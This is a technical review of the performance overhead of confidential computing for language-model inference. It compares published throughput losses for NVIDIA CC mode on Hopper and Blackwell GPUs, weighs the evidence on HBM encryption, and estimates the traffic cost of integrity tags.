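Many large language models use a mixture of experts. Their layers contain many groups of weights, called experts, and the model selects a few of them for each token, so the chip can't predict which weights it will read next.

Hua and colleagues answered a similar objection about dynamic pruning, in which a network skips some calculations depending on the input. Reading data doesn't change its version number, so the chip can skip reads or make them in any order. It can also skip writes if it never reads the skipped locations later. To test this, they emulated MgX's encryption in software with several pruning methods. With one method, the number of accesses to ResNet-50's layer outputs ranged from 1.94 to 2.24 million per image. They tested only whether the scheme worked and didn't measure its speed.

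The same argument applies to experts during inference, since the chip reads their weights but doesn't change them. It is weaker for designs that use one tag for a whole layer or model. Seculator's check requires the chip to read all the data a layer produced, and Shrivastava and Sarangi exclude networks that skip work based on data values. SeDA's single tag for all the weights would fail similarly, because a decode step that uses only some experts never reads the rest. Giving each expert its own tag would solve this with little overhead, because experts are large.

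Expert routing also weakens the protection. Hua and colleagues say that GuardNN reveals nothing through memory addresses because a network without dynamic pruning accesses memory in the same pattern for every input. In a mixture-of-experts model, the pattern depends on which experts the model uses, so someone who taps the memory bus can identify them even though the weights are encrypted. Hiding the addresses would require further techniques, and the figures above don't include their overhead.

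Training is less predictable than inference. According to Han and colleagues, software for training language models splits and merges tensors while it runs, which makes it hard for a programmer to specify the right version number for each write. They make this criticism of SoftVN, an earlier design that requires the program to declare its tensors. TensorTEE's CPU instead detects tensors from the order of memory accesses.

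### GPU caches and HBM

GPUs are the least suited to these designs. An accelerator like CHaiDNN moves whole blocks between memory and on-chip buffers under the program's control, while a GPU's caches fetch memory in 32-byte pieces and write changed data back when they need the space. If one tag covered 1 KB, the GPU would have to fetch 32 times as much data to check one piece. This matters little when a program reads the weights in order, because it soon needs the rest of the block, but it is very wasteful for scattered reads.

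A more basic problem is that a GPU's cache may write the same line back to memory twice during one operation. If the GPU derived the version number from the layer, both writes would get the same number and use the same encryption pad. To avoid this, the GPU has to count the writes that reach memory, as the common-counters design does. The average losses of 2.9% and 13.9% in the simulation of that design are a better guide to today's GPUs than MgX's figures.

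The accelerator simulations also used much slower memory than current AI chips have. MgX's two DDR3 channels provided about 21 GB per second, based on their width and clock speed, and SeDA's server chip had 20 GB per second. The TPU v5e in the earlier example reads its HBM at 820 GB per second.

Slow memory doesn't make the results look better than they should. The proportion of extra traffic depends on the size of the blocks and tags, not on the bandwidth. SeDA's server chip could perform about 131 trillion operations per second, two-thirds of the TPU v5e's rate, but had only one-fortieth of the TPU's bandwidth. It was therefore much more likely to be waiting for memory, which makes the effect of any extra traffic easier to see.

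Encryption engines must also keep up with memory bandwidth. A chip with 820 GB per second of bandwidth needs engines about 40 times as fast as one with 20 GB per second, and the GuardNN prototype lost speed because its engines were too slow even for an FPGA. The Volta simulation by Yuan and colleagues suggests that engines can be made fast enough, since its engines kept up with similar bandwidth with little slowdown. But it used general-purpose methods for the tags and the integrity tree, and none of these simulations combines HBM-class bandwidth with version numbers computed on the chip.

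## Published losses on confidential GPUs, from one per cent to more than half

Nobody can buy the accelerators in those simulations, but NVIDIA has sold GPUs with CC mode since 2023, and anyone who rents one can measure how much the mode slows inference. Published throughput losses for inference range from too small to measure to 57%. One study reports 62.8%, though it is unclear what that percentage is relative to.

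NVIDIA puts the loss at a few per cent, and some independent measurements on single GPUs from its older Hopper generation agree. Other authors, including two companies that sell confidential computing, find that an operator who turns on CC mode without adapting the software can lose from a tenth to more than half of the throughput. Both sides have real measurements, so they mostly disagree about which set-up is normal.

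### The case for a few per cent

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of the performance of an unprotected system, the lowest loss in any official figures. NVIDIA tested Qwen3.5-397B, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion weights stored at one byte each, on an HGX B300, a server platform with up to eight GPUs of the current Blackwell generation. The prompts were 1,024 and 8,192 tokens long, and the answers were 1,024 tokens.

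| Simultaneous requests | Throughput loss, short prompts | Throughput loss, long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Only two of the 14 settings reach 98%. The loss averages 3.9% overall, 4.9% with short prompts and 2.8% with long ones. The differences between neighbouring rows may be partly noise. NVIDIA doesn't state how many times it repeated each run, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* found that single runs on a similar system vary by about two percentage points.

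NVIDIA served the model with SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, and modified both SGLang and a library it uses. Some of these changes were made specifically to reduce the performance loss from CC mode, so an operator who installs the same SGLang release without them may see a larger loss.

Both runs took place in a virtual machine, so the figures exclude any slowdown from virtualization itself. This is the right comparison for a cloud customer, who would rent a virtual machine anyway. A laboratory that runs its models directly on its own servers would have to add the slowdown from virtualization.

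NVIDIA ran the baseline without SGLang's symmetric-memory option, which can speed up the exchange of partial results between GPUs by using buffers laid out identically on each one. The fastest exchanges use the multicast feature of the switch between the GPUs, and CC mode blocks multicast on Blackwell. An operator who doesn't need CC mode could turn the option on, which might make the unprotected server faster than NVIDIA's baseline. If so, the real loss is larger than the table shows. NVIDIA published no run with the option on, so the size of the effect is unknown.

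The post also leaves out the number of GPUs and how NVIDIA divided the model among them. The 397 GB of weights need at least two, because a B300 has 288 GB of memory. The post doesn't report time to first token either, although NVIDIA lists it among the metrics it collected.

Chrapek and colleagues found a similar loss on older hardware. They rented one H100, a Hopper GPU, from Microsoft's Azure cloud and ran Llama 2 7B on it with vLLM, another open-source serving program. The loss fell from 7.5% to 4.4% as they increased the batch size and prompt length. They measured the baseline on a separate rented machine of the matching non-confidential type, so small differences between the machines may have affected the result. Intel partly funded the study.

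The idea that CC mode adds only a few per cent overhead goes back to an earlier study by Phala Network, a company that runs confidential-computing services. In that study, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran three models in vLLM on an H100 and on an H200, a Hopper GPU with faster memory. They reported an overhead below 7% for most typical queries and nearly zero for larger models.

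| Model, one request at a time | Throughput loss on H100 | Throughput loss on H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.9% | 8.8% |
| Phi-3 14B | 4.6% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 4-bit weights | none | 2.3% |

The H200 result for the smallest model is above the headline figure. The time to the first token rose by 18% to 26% for the two smaller models, which was more than throughput fell. This added 5 to 11 ms, a delay no user would notice.

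The near-zero result for the 70B model is weak evidence, because the model ran extremely slowly with or without CC mode. Its 4-bit weights take up 35 GB, which the H100 in the test can read in 9 ms, yet the model needed about 400 ms per token. On the 8B model, CC mode added 0.56 ms per token. The same delay would add only 0.14% to 400 ms, far too little to show up in the measurement. A well-tuned 70B model would need much less time per token, so the same delay would be a larger share of it.

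### An H100 at full load

A more recent H100 study, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), found losses two to three times as high as those of Chrapek and colleagues. The researchers work at Anonym, part of Mozilla. They rented a single H100 from Google Cloud and compared a confidential machine with a standard one of the same type. They tested Mistral 7B and Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, but don't name the program that served the models.

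The main reported throughput gaps are 17.7% for Mistral and 21.1% for Qwen3. These are percentages of the confidential server's throughput, so they show how much extra hardware an operator would need to make up the loss. The losses are 15.0% and 17.5% relative to the unprotected server, which is the baseline used elsewhere in this comparison.

These figures come from a test in which requests arrived at a fixed rate, 10 per second for Mistral and 5 per second for Qwen3. The time to the first token rose by 21.8% for Mistral and 27.8% for Qwen3. But even without CC mode, Mistral's first token took almost five minutes to arrive, which suggests that the server was badly overloaded and requests spent most of that time in a queue.

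The second test supports this. Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress, starting a new one whenever one finished. The unprotected server completed at most 1.54 Mistral requests or 1.01 Qwen3 requests per second, a fifth or less of the rates in the first test. Judging by the reported speeds and times, requests in both tests were about 1,000 tokens long. The longer wait for the first token is therefore mostly due to a slower-moving queue, and is a poor guide to what a user of a well-run service would experience.

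The second test, which found losses of 10% to 17%, is the better guide to capacity. With Mistral, both servers kept gaining throughput until they had 80 to 100 requests in progress. With Qwen3, the confidential server reached its limit of 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests in progress, while the unprotected server improved from 0.97 to 1.01 requests per second as the number in progress rose from 32 to 40.

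That last improvement is small for an average of three trials, but the waiting times follow the same pattern. At 32 requests, the median time to the first token was 2.9 seconds on the unprotected server and 20.8 seconds on the confidential one, because requests had already begun to queue there. At 40 and 50 requests, with both servers full, the difference was only 9.7%. An operator who tests CC mode at low load could therefore underestimate how many servers a busy service needs. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

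They also found higher losses for the larger model in the fixed-rate test, whereas Zhu and colleagues had found lower ones. The comparison is misleading because Qwen3-30B uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token, fewer than Mistral's 7 billion. The amount of computation per token probably matters more than model size.

### Losses with unmodified software

Tinfoil incurs the overhead of CC mode on every token it serves. Verma and Drean tested Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s with an unmodified version of vLLM, and measured the losses used in the earlier conversion example, 48% with one request and 30% with 32. With four requests, the time per token rose by 99% and throughput fell by 48%. With 16, the time per token rose by 69% and throughput fell by 37%. The tests with one and four requests used short prompts, and those with 16 and 32 used long ones.

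In another comparison on the same hardware, the losses were 54% with one request, 57% with four and 32% with 128. Verma and Drean don't explain why the two comparisons gave different losses for the same number of requests, but they usually ran each setting only once. In both, the server lost about half its output with few requests and almost a third when full.

NVIDIA's and Tinfoil's tests both used B300s and very large models, but with 32 requests NVIDIA lost 1.0% or 6.3%, while Tinfoil lost 30%. The comparison isn't controlled, because the tests used different models and serving programs, and may also have divided the models among GPUs differently.

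Tinfoil's results are for a single B300, so they exclude traffic between GPUs. With eight simultaneous requests, CC mode reduced Gemma 4 31B's throughput by 22.0% when prompts and answers were 128 tokens each, and by 11.0% when prompts were 8,192 tokens and answers were 512. With the longer prompts and answers, the GPU had more work per request, so the overhead of CC mode was a smaller part of the total.

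Speculative decoding speeds up generation by guessing several tokens ahead and having the model check them together. According to Verma and Drean, turning it on raised the single-GPU overhead of CC mode on Blackwell from between 21% and 26% to about 70%. CC mode can therefore cancel much of the technique's speedup.

With TensorRT-LLM, a serving program that NVIDIA has adapted to CC mode, Verma and Drean measured an increase of only about 1% in the time per token. They don't claim that larger losses are unavoidable, but they object to the promise that customers can move existing software into CC mode without changing it. vLLM is among the most widely used serving programs, so its results are a fair measure of the performance an operator gets by just turning the mode on. Those results will become outdated if vLLM adopts the same changes as TensorRT-LLM.

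Phala has also raised its estimate. Hang Yin, who worked on the 2024 study, co-wrote *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), which reports that vLLM on a B300 loses 13% to 27% of its throughput in CC mode. The same software lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000, a slower Blackwell GPU. Yin and Wang conclude that the relative loss grows as GPUs get faster, because computing time shrinks but CC mode's delays don't. Their figures also come from single runs. They recovered most of the loss by changing the software.

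Tests on Hopper can also show high losses. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that protects an application from administrators who can enter its confidential virtual machine. The paper reports that the system adds no overhead compared with a virtual machine already in CC mode. It also compares CC mode with an ordinary virtual machine, using an H200, Llama 3.1 8B and an early-2025 version of TensorRT-LLM.

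They put the throughput loss from CC mode at 62.8% at a batch size of one and 35.0% at 64. These figures are probably not all relative to the unprotected machine. They also report that the time between tokens rose by 35.2% to 73.9%, which would reduce throughput by 26% to 42%. At least one of the two sets of figures must therefore use a different base from the one the paper gives. Even the lower set of losses is several times what Chrapek and colleagues measured with a similar model on an H100.

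Part of the difference may come from the speed of the test system. Schambach and colleagues stored the weights at one byte each, so the H200 could in principle read them all in 1.7 ms. In Phala's 2024 study, CC mode added 0.73 ms per token for the same model on an H200. That delay would be a small part of a slow system's step time but a large share of a step lasting two or three milliseconds.

### Swapping models in and out

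All the tests so far kept one model in the GPU's memory. A service that offers many rarely used models may instead load each one when requests for it arrive. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, of IBM Research and the University of Murcia, tested this on one H100 in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025).

The experiments used three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and the server could hold only one at a time. Requests for each model waited in a separate queue until the scheduler loaded that model and processed a batch. Each run lasted 20 minutes, with requests arriving irregularly, in bursts, or at a rate that gradually rose and fell.

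Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without CC mode, so CC mode reduced it by 31% to 41%. The confidential server also missed more deadlines. It answered 50% of requests within 40 seconds and 70% within 60 seconds, compared with 70% and 85% for the unprotected server. Both servers answered more than 90% within 80 seconds.

Almost all of this loss came from loading models on the confidential server, where the weights had to cross the encrypted link between CPU and GPU. Once a model was in memory, both servers processed requests at the same rate. Even the unprotected GPU spent less than half of each run on inference, so the set-up was unusually sensitive to loading times.

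The result from Martínez Ibarra and colleagues is therefore relevant to services that switch models every few minutes or must start new servers quickly when demand rises, but not to a laboratory that keeps its main model loaded for days. The result also depends partly on the loading software. Yin and Wang cut the time to load a model with 120 billion weights on a confidential B300 from 287 seconds to 8.4 seconds by using a loader designed for CC mode.

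### Comparing the measurements

The table converts all results to throughput losses relative to the unprotected system.

| Who measured | Hardware | Model | Serving software | Load | Baseline | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | HGX B300, number of GPUs not stated | Qwen3.5-397B | SGLang with added changes | 4 to 256 requests | Virtual machine, CC mode and symmetric memory off | 1.0–7.5% |
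| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2 7B | vLLM | Various batch and prompt sizes | Separate non-confidential machine | 4.4–7.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 or H200 | Three models, 8B to 70B | vLLM | One request | Same hardware, TEE mode off | 0–8.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral 7B, Qwen3-30B | Not stated | Up to 100 requests, or overload | Standard machine of the same type | 10–17% |
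| Verma and Drean | One B300 | Gemma 4 31B | vLLM | 8 requests | TDX and CC mode off | 11–22% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Several | vLLM | Various | CC mode off | 13–27% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | TensorRT-LLM, early 2025 | Batches of 1 to 64 | Virtual machine, TDX and CC mode off | 26–63%, base unclear |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Kimi K2.6 | vLLM | 1 to 128 requests | TDX and CC mode off | 30–57% |
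| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Three models in turn, 7B to 8B | PyTorch with the authors' own scheduler | Mixed traffic with model swapping | CC mode off | 31–41% |

Many of these authors have a commercial interest in the results. NVIDIA sells the GPUs, Tinfoil sells confidential inference, and Phala runs confidential-computing services. Phala's 2024 study also received grants from io.net and the IOG Foundation. Two authors of the EnclaveX paper work for Scontain, which makes the software EnclaveX builds on, and another works for the cloud provider STACKIT.

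All these companies benefit if customers believe that protection reduces performance only slightly. The high losses reported by Tinfoil and Phala are more credible than they would be from a competitor, because they make the companies' own products look slow. But both companies have worked on changes to vLLM that reduce the loss, and a high starting figure makes those improvements look larger.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* comes closest to reconciling the results. It reports losses of 1% to 3% on well-configured B200s and 30% to 40% with standard software, and most of the results in the table fall between 1% and 40%. But standard software can't fully explain the larger losses, because Chrapek and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues also ran ordinary versions of vLLM and lost less than 10%.

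CC mode added about 4 ms per token for Gemma 4 31B in both Tinfoil's short test and its long one, although the percentage loss was twice as high in the short test. Without CC mode, the model produced 569.3 tokens per second for eight requests in the short test, so each request received a token every 14.1 ms on average. CC mode lengthened this interval to 18.0 ms. In the long test, the interval grew from 29.4 to 33.0 ms. These averages include prefill time, so they are only approximate.

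Load and prompt length explain why one system can lose 11% in one test and 22% in the next, but not why CC mode added about 4 ms per token there, roughly seven times the 0.56 ms it added for Llama 3.1 8B on Phala's H100. An extra 4 ms per token would have cut the Llama model's throughput by about 35% instead of 7%. Phala's test used a different GPU generation, vLLM version, model and number of requests. To predict the loss, an operator therefore needs to know how long a decode step takes without protection and how many milliseconds CC mode adds to it on the particular combination of GPU and software.

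## Whether the GPU benchmarks measure memory encryption, and what encrypted CPU memory shows

CC mode encrypts the links between chips. A benchmark of CC mode measures the overhead of memory encryption only if the GPU also encrypts its own memory, and Hopper GPUs don't. Published accounts conflict on whether Blackwell GPUs with HBM do, but most of the evidence indicates that they don't. The closest test on real hardware is therefore a study of language models on CPUs, where protection added about 5% to 11% overhead on a single processor.

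### How a GPU can protect memory without encrypting it

In CC mode, an H100 divides its HBM into a protected region and an unprotected one. Hardware firewalls block the CPU and other GPUs from the protected region, and the engines that copy data out of it encrypt the data first. The weights and the KV cache are plaintext inside the region. The firewalls control access without adding bytes to a read, so the GPU reads its memory at full speed.

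NVIDIA publishes few details of CC mode's design, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed much of it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) by intercepting the traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip. They state that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory while the GPU works on them. To read them, an attacker would have to open the package and probe the HBM or the wiring inside, with a high chance of destroying the chip. The threat model for CC mode excludes such attacks.

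That argument doesn't apply to GDDR memory, which is outside the package. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes state that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external video memory (NVIDIA, 2025), which is 96 GB of GDDR7 according to NVIDIA's *Where AI and Graphics Converge*. The entries for Hopper and the B200 in the same release notes describe encrypted transfers to the CPU but don't mention memory encryption, which NVIDIA would probably have listed if the B200 encrypted its HBM.

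### Conflicting accounts of Blackwell's HBM

The main claim to the contrary comes from Chrapek and colleagues, who write that the H100 leaves its HBM unencrypted but that the B100, an early Blackwell GPU, encrypts it. They cite no source for the B100 claim and did not test a B100, because no cloud provider offered one in CC mode at the time.

Verma and Drean, who did test Blackwell GPUs, say that HBM is unencrypted on both generations. Their explanation, that CC mode encrypts everything that leaves the die, is slightly wrong because HBM consists of separate dies stacked beside the GPU. Their own list fits a boundary at the edge of the package.

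*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* is inconsistent about whether GPU memory is encrypted. Its introduction describes weights and data as encrypted "in GPU memory", but a later passage says only that they are protected there, which would also be true if a firewall blocked access to unencrypted memory. The paper attributes the overhead of CC mode to encrypted copies, encrypted commands, encrypted NVLink traffic and the loss of multicast, and does not list HBM encryption as a cause. The paper takes NVIDIA's security guarantees as given and does not test them.

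In NVIDIA's own white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) also leave it unclear whether HBM is encrypted. They write that the GPU encrypts data on every path into and out of it, and decrypts incoming data before processing it. They aim to stop attackers from tapping PCIe and DDR memory, but exclude sophisticated physical attacks. They never state that HBM is encrypted. One sentence mentions keys for encrypting "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but this may be loose wording for the data that pass between the two.

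*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that CC mode reserves a fixed 700 MB on a B200, which has 183 GB of usable memory. An 8-byte integrity tag for every 64 bytes would need about 23 GB, and even MgX's tag for every 1 KB would need 1.4 GB. The B200 therefore can't be storing tags of this kind as ordinary data, but it could still encrypt its memory in XTS mode, which takes up no extra space.

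Speed measurements can't rule out XTS encryption, because it may slow the GPU too little to notice. In the Volta simulation by Yuan and colleagues, direct encryption with fast enough engines reduced performance by 1.3%. In the Confidential.ai paper, a synthetic decode step on a B200 took 3.6% longer in CC mode when the GPU ran it from a single recorded command. Anything CC mode does to HBM added at most 3.6% to that step, which could easily include a 1% slowdown from encryption.

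In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises that its next generation, Vera Rubin, will protect GPU memory across a rack of 72 GPUs, but doesn't specify whether by encryption or access control.

| GPU | Link to the CPU | Links between GPUs | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 (Hopper) | Encrypted | Unencrypted | HBM, unencrypted |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | Encrypted | Encrypted | HBM, probably unencrypted |
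| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition (Blackwell) | Encrypted | None in CC mode as of August 2025 | GDDR7, encrypted |
| Rubin | Protected, method not stated | Protected, method not stated | Protected, method not stated |

### What the GPU results leave out

If HBM is unencrypted, neither a 2% throughput loss in CC mode nor Tinfoil's losses of 30% to 57% show how much encrypting it would reduce throughput.

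The benchmarks include some memory encryption on the CPU side. When Verma and Drean turned on CC mode, they also turned on TDX, which encrypts the host's DRAM. But they note that only a few kilobytes cross between the CPU and GPU for each token, while the GPU reads many gigabytes from its HBM in the same step. Encrypting host memory therefore has little direct effect on decode speed.

The RTX PRO 6000 may be an exception. If Yin and Wang tested the Server Edition, and if the card encrypts its memory only in CC mode, then the 10% loss they measured includes the slowdown from encrypting GDDR7. It also includes the slowdown from the encrypted link to the CPU, so memory encryption alone must have caused a loss of less than 10% in that test. The B300 lost more with the same software, although its memory is probably unencrypted.

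This result is the closest we have to a measurement of memory encryption on a GPU, but nobody has separated the two costs. NVIDIA's release notes don't mention tags or replay protection for the GPU's memory, so the result applies at most to encryption.

### Language models in encrypted CPU memory

In a TEE, a CPU decrypts every weight it reads from DRAM. Chrapek and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion weights on two Intel servers. Each server had two Emerald Rapids processors, with 32 cores per processor in one server and 60 in the other. Intel partly funded the study and provided the hardware.

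The experiments used Intel's extension to PyTorch, which was the fastest of the programs compared and uses the matrix units built into these processors. The weights were stored in either bfloat16, which takes two bytes per weight, or int8, which takes one.

The study compared four set-ups:

- the model running directly on the server, with no protection;
- the model in an SGX enclave, also directly on the server;
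- the model in an ordinary virtual machine;
- the model in a virtual machine protected by TDX.

Comparing TDX with an ordinary virtual machine separates the overhead of protection from that of virtualization. On a single socket of the smaller server, with 1,024-token prompts and 128-token answers, the ordinary virtual machine added 1.8% to 5.4% overhead compared with running directly on the server. TDX added 5.5% to 10.7% compared with running directly on the server, but only 3.0% to 7.0% compared with the ordinary virtual machine. So a large part of the TDX overhead comes from running any virtual machine.

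SGX added 4.8% to 6.2% overhead without any virtualization. TDX added a similar amount to the virtual machine, which suggests that encrypted memory accounts for much of the overhead in both. But both figures also include other effects. SGX slows the program whenever it leaves the enclave, for example to read a file, and TDX changes how the machine manages its memory.

Five other models of 6 to 8 billion weights had overheads of 3.1% to 13.1%, so Llama 2 is not a special case. Chrapek and colleagues expect similar results from AMD's equivalent of TDX, because it relies on similar mechanisms.

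Chrapek and colleagues then timed each part of the 7B model under TDX. The parts that lost the most time were self-attention, which reads the KV cache, and a multiplication step in the feed-forward layers. Both move a lot of data, so they conclude that memory encryption is a major contributor to the overhead. The normalization layers had larger percentage overheads, but they took only 3% of the time and the measurements were noisy.

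Part of the time TDX adds per token doesn't shrink along with the weights. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two nearly halved the time per token but increased TDX's percentage overhead. If TDX had slowed every byte equally, that percentage would have stayed the same.

### The effect of batch size and prompt length

Slower reads should matter less with larger batches, and the results from the larger server roughly fit this. With bfloat16 weights on one socket, the throughput loss under TDX fell from 7–10% with small batches to 4–7% at a batch size of around 512, where throughput stopped rising. With int8 weights, the loss fell from 9–11% to 6% or less at a batch size of 64. The bfloat16 loss was lowest, about 2%, at a batch size of 64, so it did not fall steadily.

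For the same reason, the overhead fell as prompts grew to about 2,048 tokens in a test with 64 simultaneous requests. It then rose again, which Chrapek and colleagues attribute to the KV cache becoming too large for the processor's own caches.

Llama 2 7B stores about 0.5 MB of keys and values per token, so the KV cache for 64 requests of 2,048 tokens takes up about 69 GB, compared with 14 GB for the weights. At that point, most of the processor's memory traffic is for the KV cache, and a larger batch doesn't help.

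But the overhead of the ordinary virtual machine also rose with long prompts, so encryption can't have caused the whole increase. Some of it came from translating memory addresses, which takes longer in a virtual machine.

### Page size and memory placement

When the model ran across both sockets, TDX added an overhead of 12.1% to 23.8%, about twice as much as on one socket. If the higher figure refers to latency, it corresponds to a throughput loss of 19%. Most of the extra overhead on two sockets is unrelated to DRAM encryption.

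Page size is one cause of the overhead. A processor manages memory in pages and keeps a small table of recent address translations, so it works faster when a few large pages cover all the data. The 14 GB of weights in the 7B model fill about 14 pages of 1 GB, or about 7,000 pages of 2 MB. Chrapek and colleagues found that TDX used 2 MB pages even when they had reserved 1 GB pages for it. In ordinary virtual machines, they measured an overhead of 3.2% to 5.2% from the smaller pages.

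The placement of data in memory also affects speed. Each socket has its own DRAM and reads it faster than the DRAM attached to the other socket. An operator normally assigns each part of a virtual machine to a particular socket, but the TDX software did not apply these assignments. With the 70B model, TDX was noticeably slower than a virtual machine with correct placement, though faster than one with no placement.

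Overheads were even higher with SGX, at up to 230%. SGX presented the memory of both sockets as a single block, so all the data could end up on one socket. A setting that divides each socket into smaller memory zones caused a similar problem even on one socket, raising the overhead from about 5% to 42%. Chrapek and colleagues turned the setting off for their other tests.

The table separates these effects as far as the measurements allow.

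| Comparison | Sockets | Overhead | What the overhead includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary virtual machine against no virtual machine | One | 1.8–5.4% | Virtualization |
| SGX against no protection | One | 4.8–6.2% | Memory encryption, leaving the enclave |
| TDX against ordinary virtual machine | One | 3.0–7.0% | Memory encryption, other TDX work |
| 2 MB pages against 1 GB pages | Two | 3.2–5.2% | Page size |
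| TDX against virtual machine with 2 MB pages | Two | 4–10% | Memory encryption, link encryption, poor placement |
| TDX against no virtual machine | Two | 12.1–23.8% | All of the above except SGX's costs |

Excluding the effect of page size, TDX's overhead was 4% to 10% on two sockets, not far above its overhead on one. The two-socket range also includes encryption on the link between the sockets, so the best estimate for encrypted DRAM itself is the single-socket figure, somewhere below 7%. Intel could fix the page-size and placement problems in software without changing the encryption.

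### Why the CPU figures don't carry over to HBM

An accelerator with complete memory protection would do more than these CPUs. TDX and the current server version of SGX use XTS encryption, keep any tags in the error-correction bits and have no integrity tree. They therefore add no metadata traffic, but they don't detect physical replay. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* lists replay among the attacks that TDX detects, which contradicts Intel's account. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks, including WireTap, that exploited the weaknesses of this kind of memory encryption.

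The CPU results therefore leave out the parts of the simulated designs that reduced performance most. In the Volta simulation, tags and the integrity tree, rather than encryption, caused most of the loss. The 3.0% to 7.0% measured for TDX is weak evidence of how much tags or an integrity tree would slow a workload.

Weaknesses in CPU protection also affect GPU users. According to Gu and colleagues, the confidential virtual machine on the CPU holds all the sensitive code and data before they go to the GPU, and it fully controls the GPU's configuration. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine can therefore undo the GPU's protection, even without access to HBM. Gu and colleagues list published flaws in both TDX and AMD's equivalent.

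The difference in bandwidth is just as large an obstacle. Each socket in the study had eight modules of DDR5 memory running at 4,800 million transfers per second. At 8 bytes per transfer, with a separate channel for each module, this gives

8 × 8 bytes × 4.8 billion per second = 307 GB per second.

According to VentureBeat, a Blackwell GPU in NVIDIA's GB300 system reads its HBM at about 8 TB per second, and a Rubin GPU will reach about 22 TB per second. These rates are 26 and 72 times the bandwidth of the CPU socket. At 16 bytes per AES block, the CPU's engines have to process at most 19 billion blocks per second, while the Blackwell GPU's would have to process 500 billion. A successful test at the CPU's rate doesn't show that it is practical to design a chip that encrypts at the GPU's rate.

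Higher bandwidth also makes it harder to hide the delay that decryption adds to each read. To keep its memory busy, a chip needs enough reads in progress to cover the delay:

extra data in flight = memory bandwidth × extra delay

If decryption adds 10 nanoseconds of delay, a CPU socket needs about 3 KB more data in flight to maintain its memory bandwidth, and the Blackwell GPU needs 80 KB more. GPUs are less affected by such delays than CPUs because they run so many threads. Even much longer decryption delays slowed the simulated Volta GPU by only a few per cent.

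The CPU result could be too high or too low for a GPU that encrypts its HBM. It includes delays specific to Intel's TEEs, which a GPU might avoid, but the CPU's encryption engines handled much less memory traffic than a GPU's would. Chrapek and colleagues expect HBM encryption to add a "non-negligible overhead" to the 4% to 8% they measured on an H100, because memory encryption slowed their CPUs significantly. That is a reasonable guess for a GPU whose encryption engines are barely fast enough. If the engines match the full bandwidth of the HBM, the simulations suggest that encryption alone would add very little overhead.

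## What encrypting HBM would add: tag traffic, chip area and power

Published opinions on the overhead of encrypting HBM differ widely. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding model weights by disguising how they are laid out in GPU memory, calls the overhead "prohibitive" because a GPU needs fast access to its weights on every pass. Yet the simulated Volta GPU lost only 1.3% of its performance when its encryption engines were fast enough. No GPU is known to encrypt its HBM, so the overhead can't be measured directly, but published figures for memory and encryption circuits allow a rough estimate.

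Tags would take up memory and bandwidth, while the circuits for encryption and authentication would take up chip area and power.

### A decode step with and without tags

All the figures in this example are estimates. The model is dense, so it uses all its weights for every token, and it has 70 billion weights at one byte each. It runs on one GPU that reads its HBM at 8 TB per second, the top of the range that Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) give for such accelerators in *HBM Is Not All You Need*. With a single short request, the KV cache is small enough to ignore, so each decode step reads 70 GB, which takes 70 / 8,000 seconds, or 8.75 ms.

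| Protection | Extra traffic | Time per step | Tokens per second | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or encryption without stored metadata | 0% | 8.75 ms | 114.3 | 0% |
| 8-byte tag per 1 KB | 0.8% | 8.82 ms | 113.4 | 0.8% |
| 8-byte tag per 512 bytes | 1.6% | 8.89 ms | 112.5 | 1.5% |
| 8-byte tag per 64 bytes | 12.5% | 9.84 ms | 101.6 | 11.1% |
| Tags, version numbers and integrity tree per 64 bytes | 26.8% | 11.09 ms | 90.1 | 21.1% |

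The table assumes that the encryption engines keep up with the memory, that the chip reads the weights in order, and that it fetches each piece of metadata once per step. A real chip could do worse. The simulated GPUs lost far more than 21% with CPU-style protection, mostly because they fetched the same metadata repeatedly.

### How large a batch hides the extra traffic

With more requests in the batch, the GPU does more arithmetic for each weight it reads. The step takes as long as the slower of the two:

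step time = max(traffic time, arithmetic time)

The arithmetic time depends on the GPU's peak speed. The example assumes 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second, about the rate of a Blackwell GPU for 8-bit numbers. Specifications sometimes list twice this rate, but the higher figure applies only to models with a regular pattern of zero weights that the chip can skip. At two operations per weight and request, a batch of b requests takes

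arithmetic time = b × 2 × 70 billion / (4.5 × 10^15) = b × 0.0311 ms.

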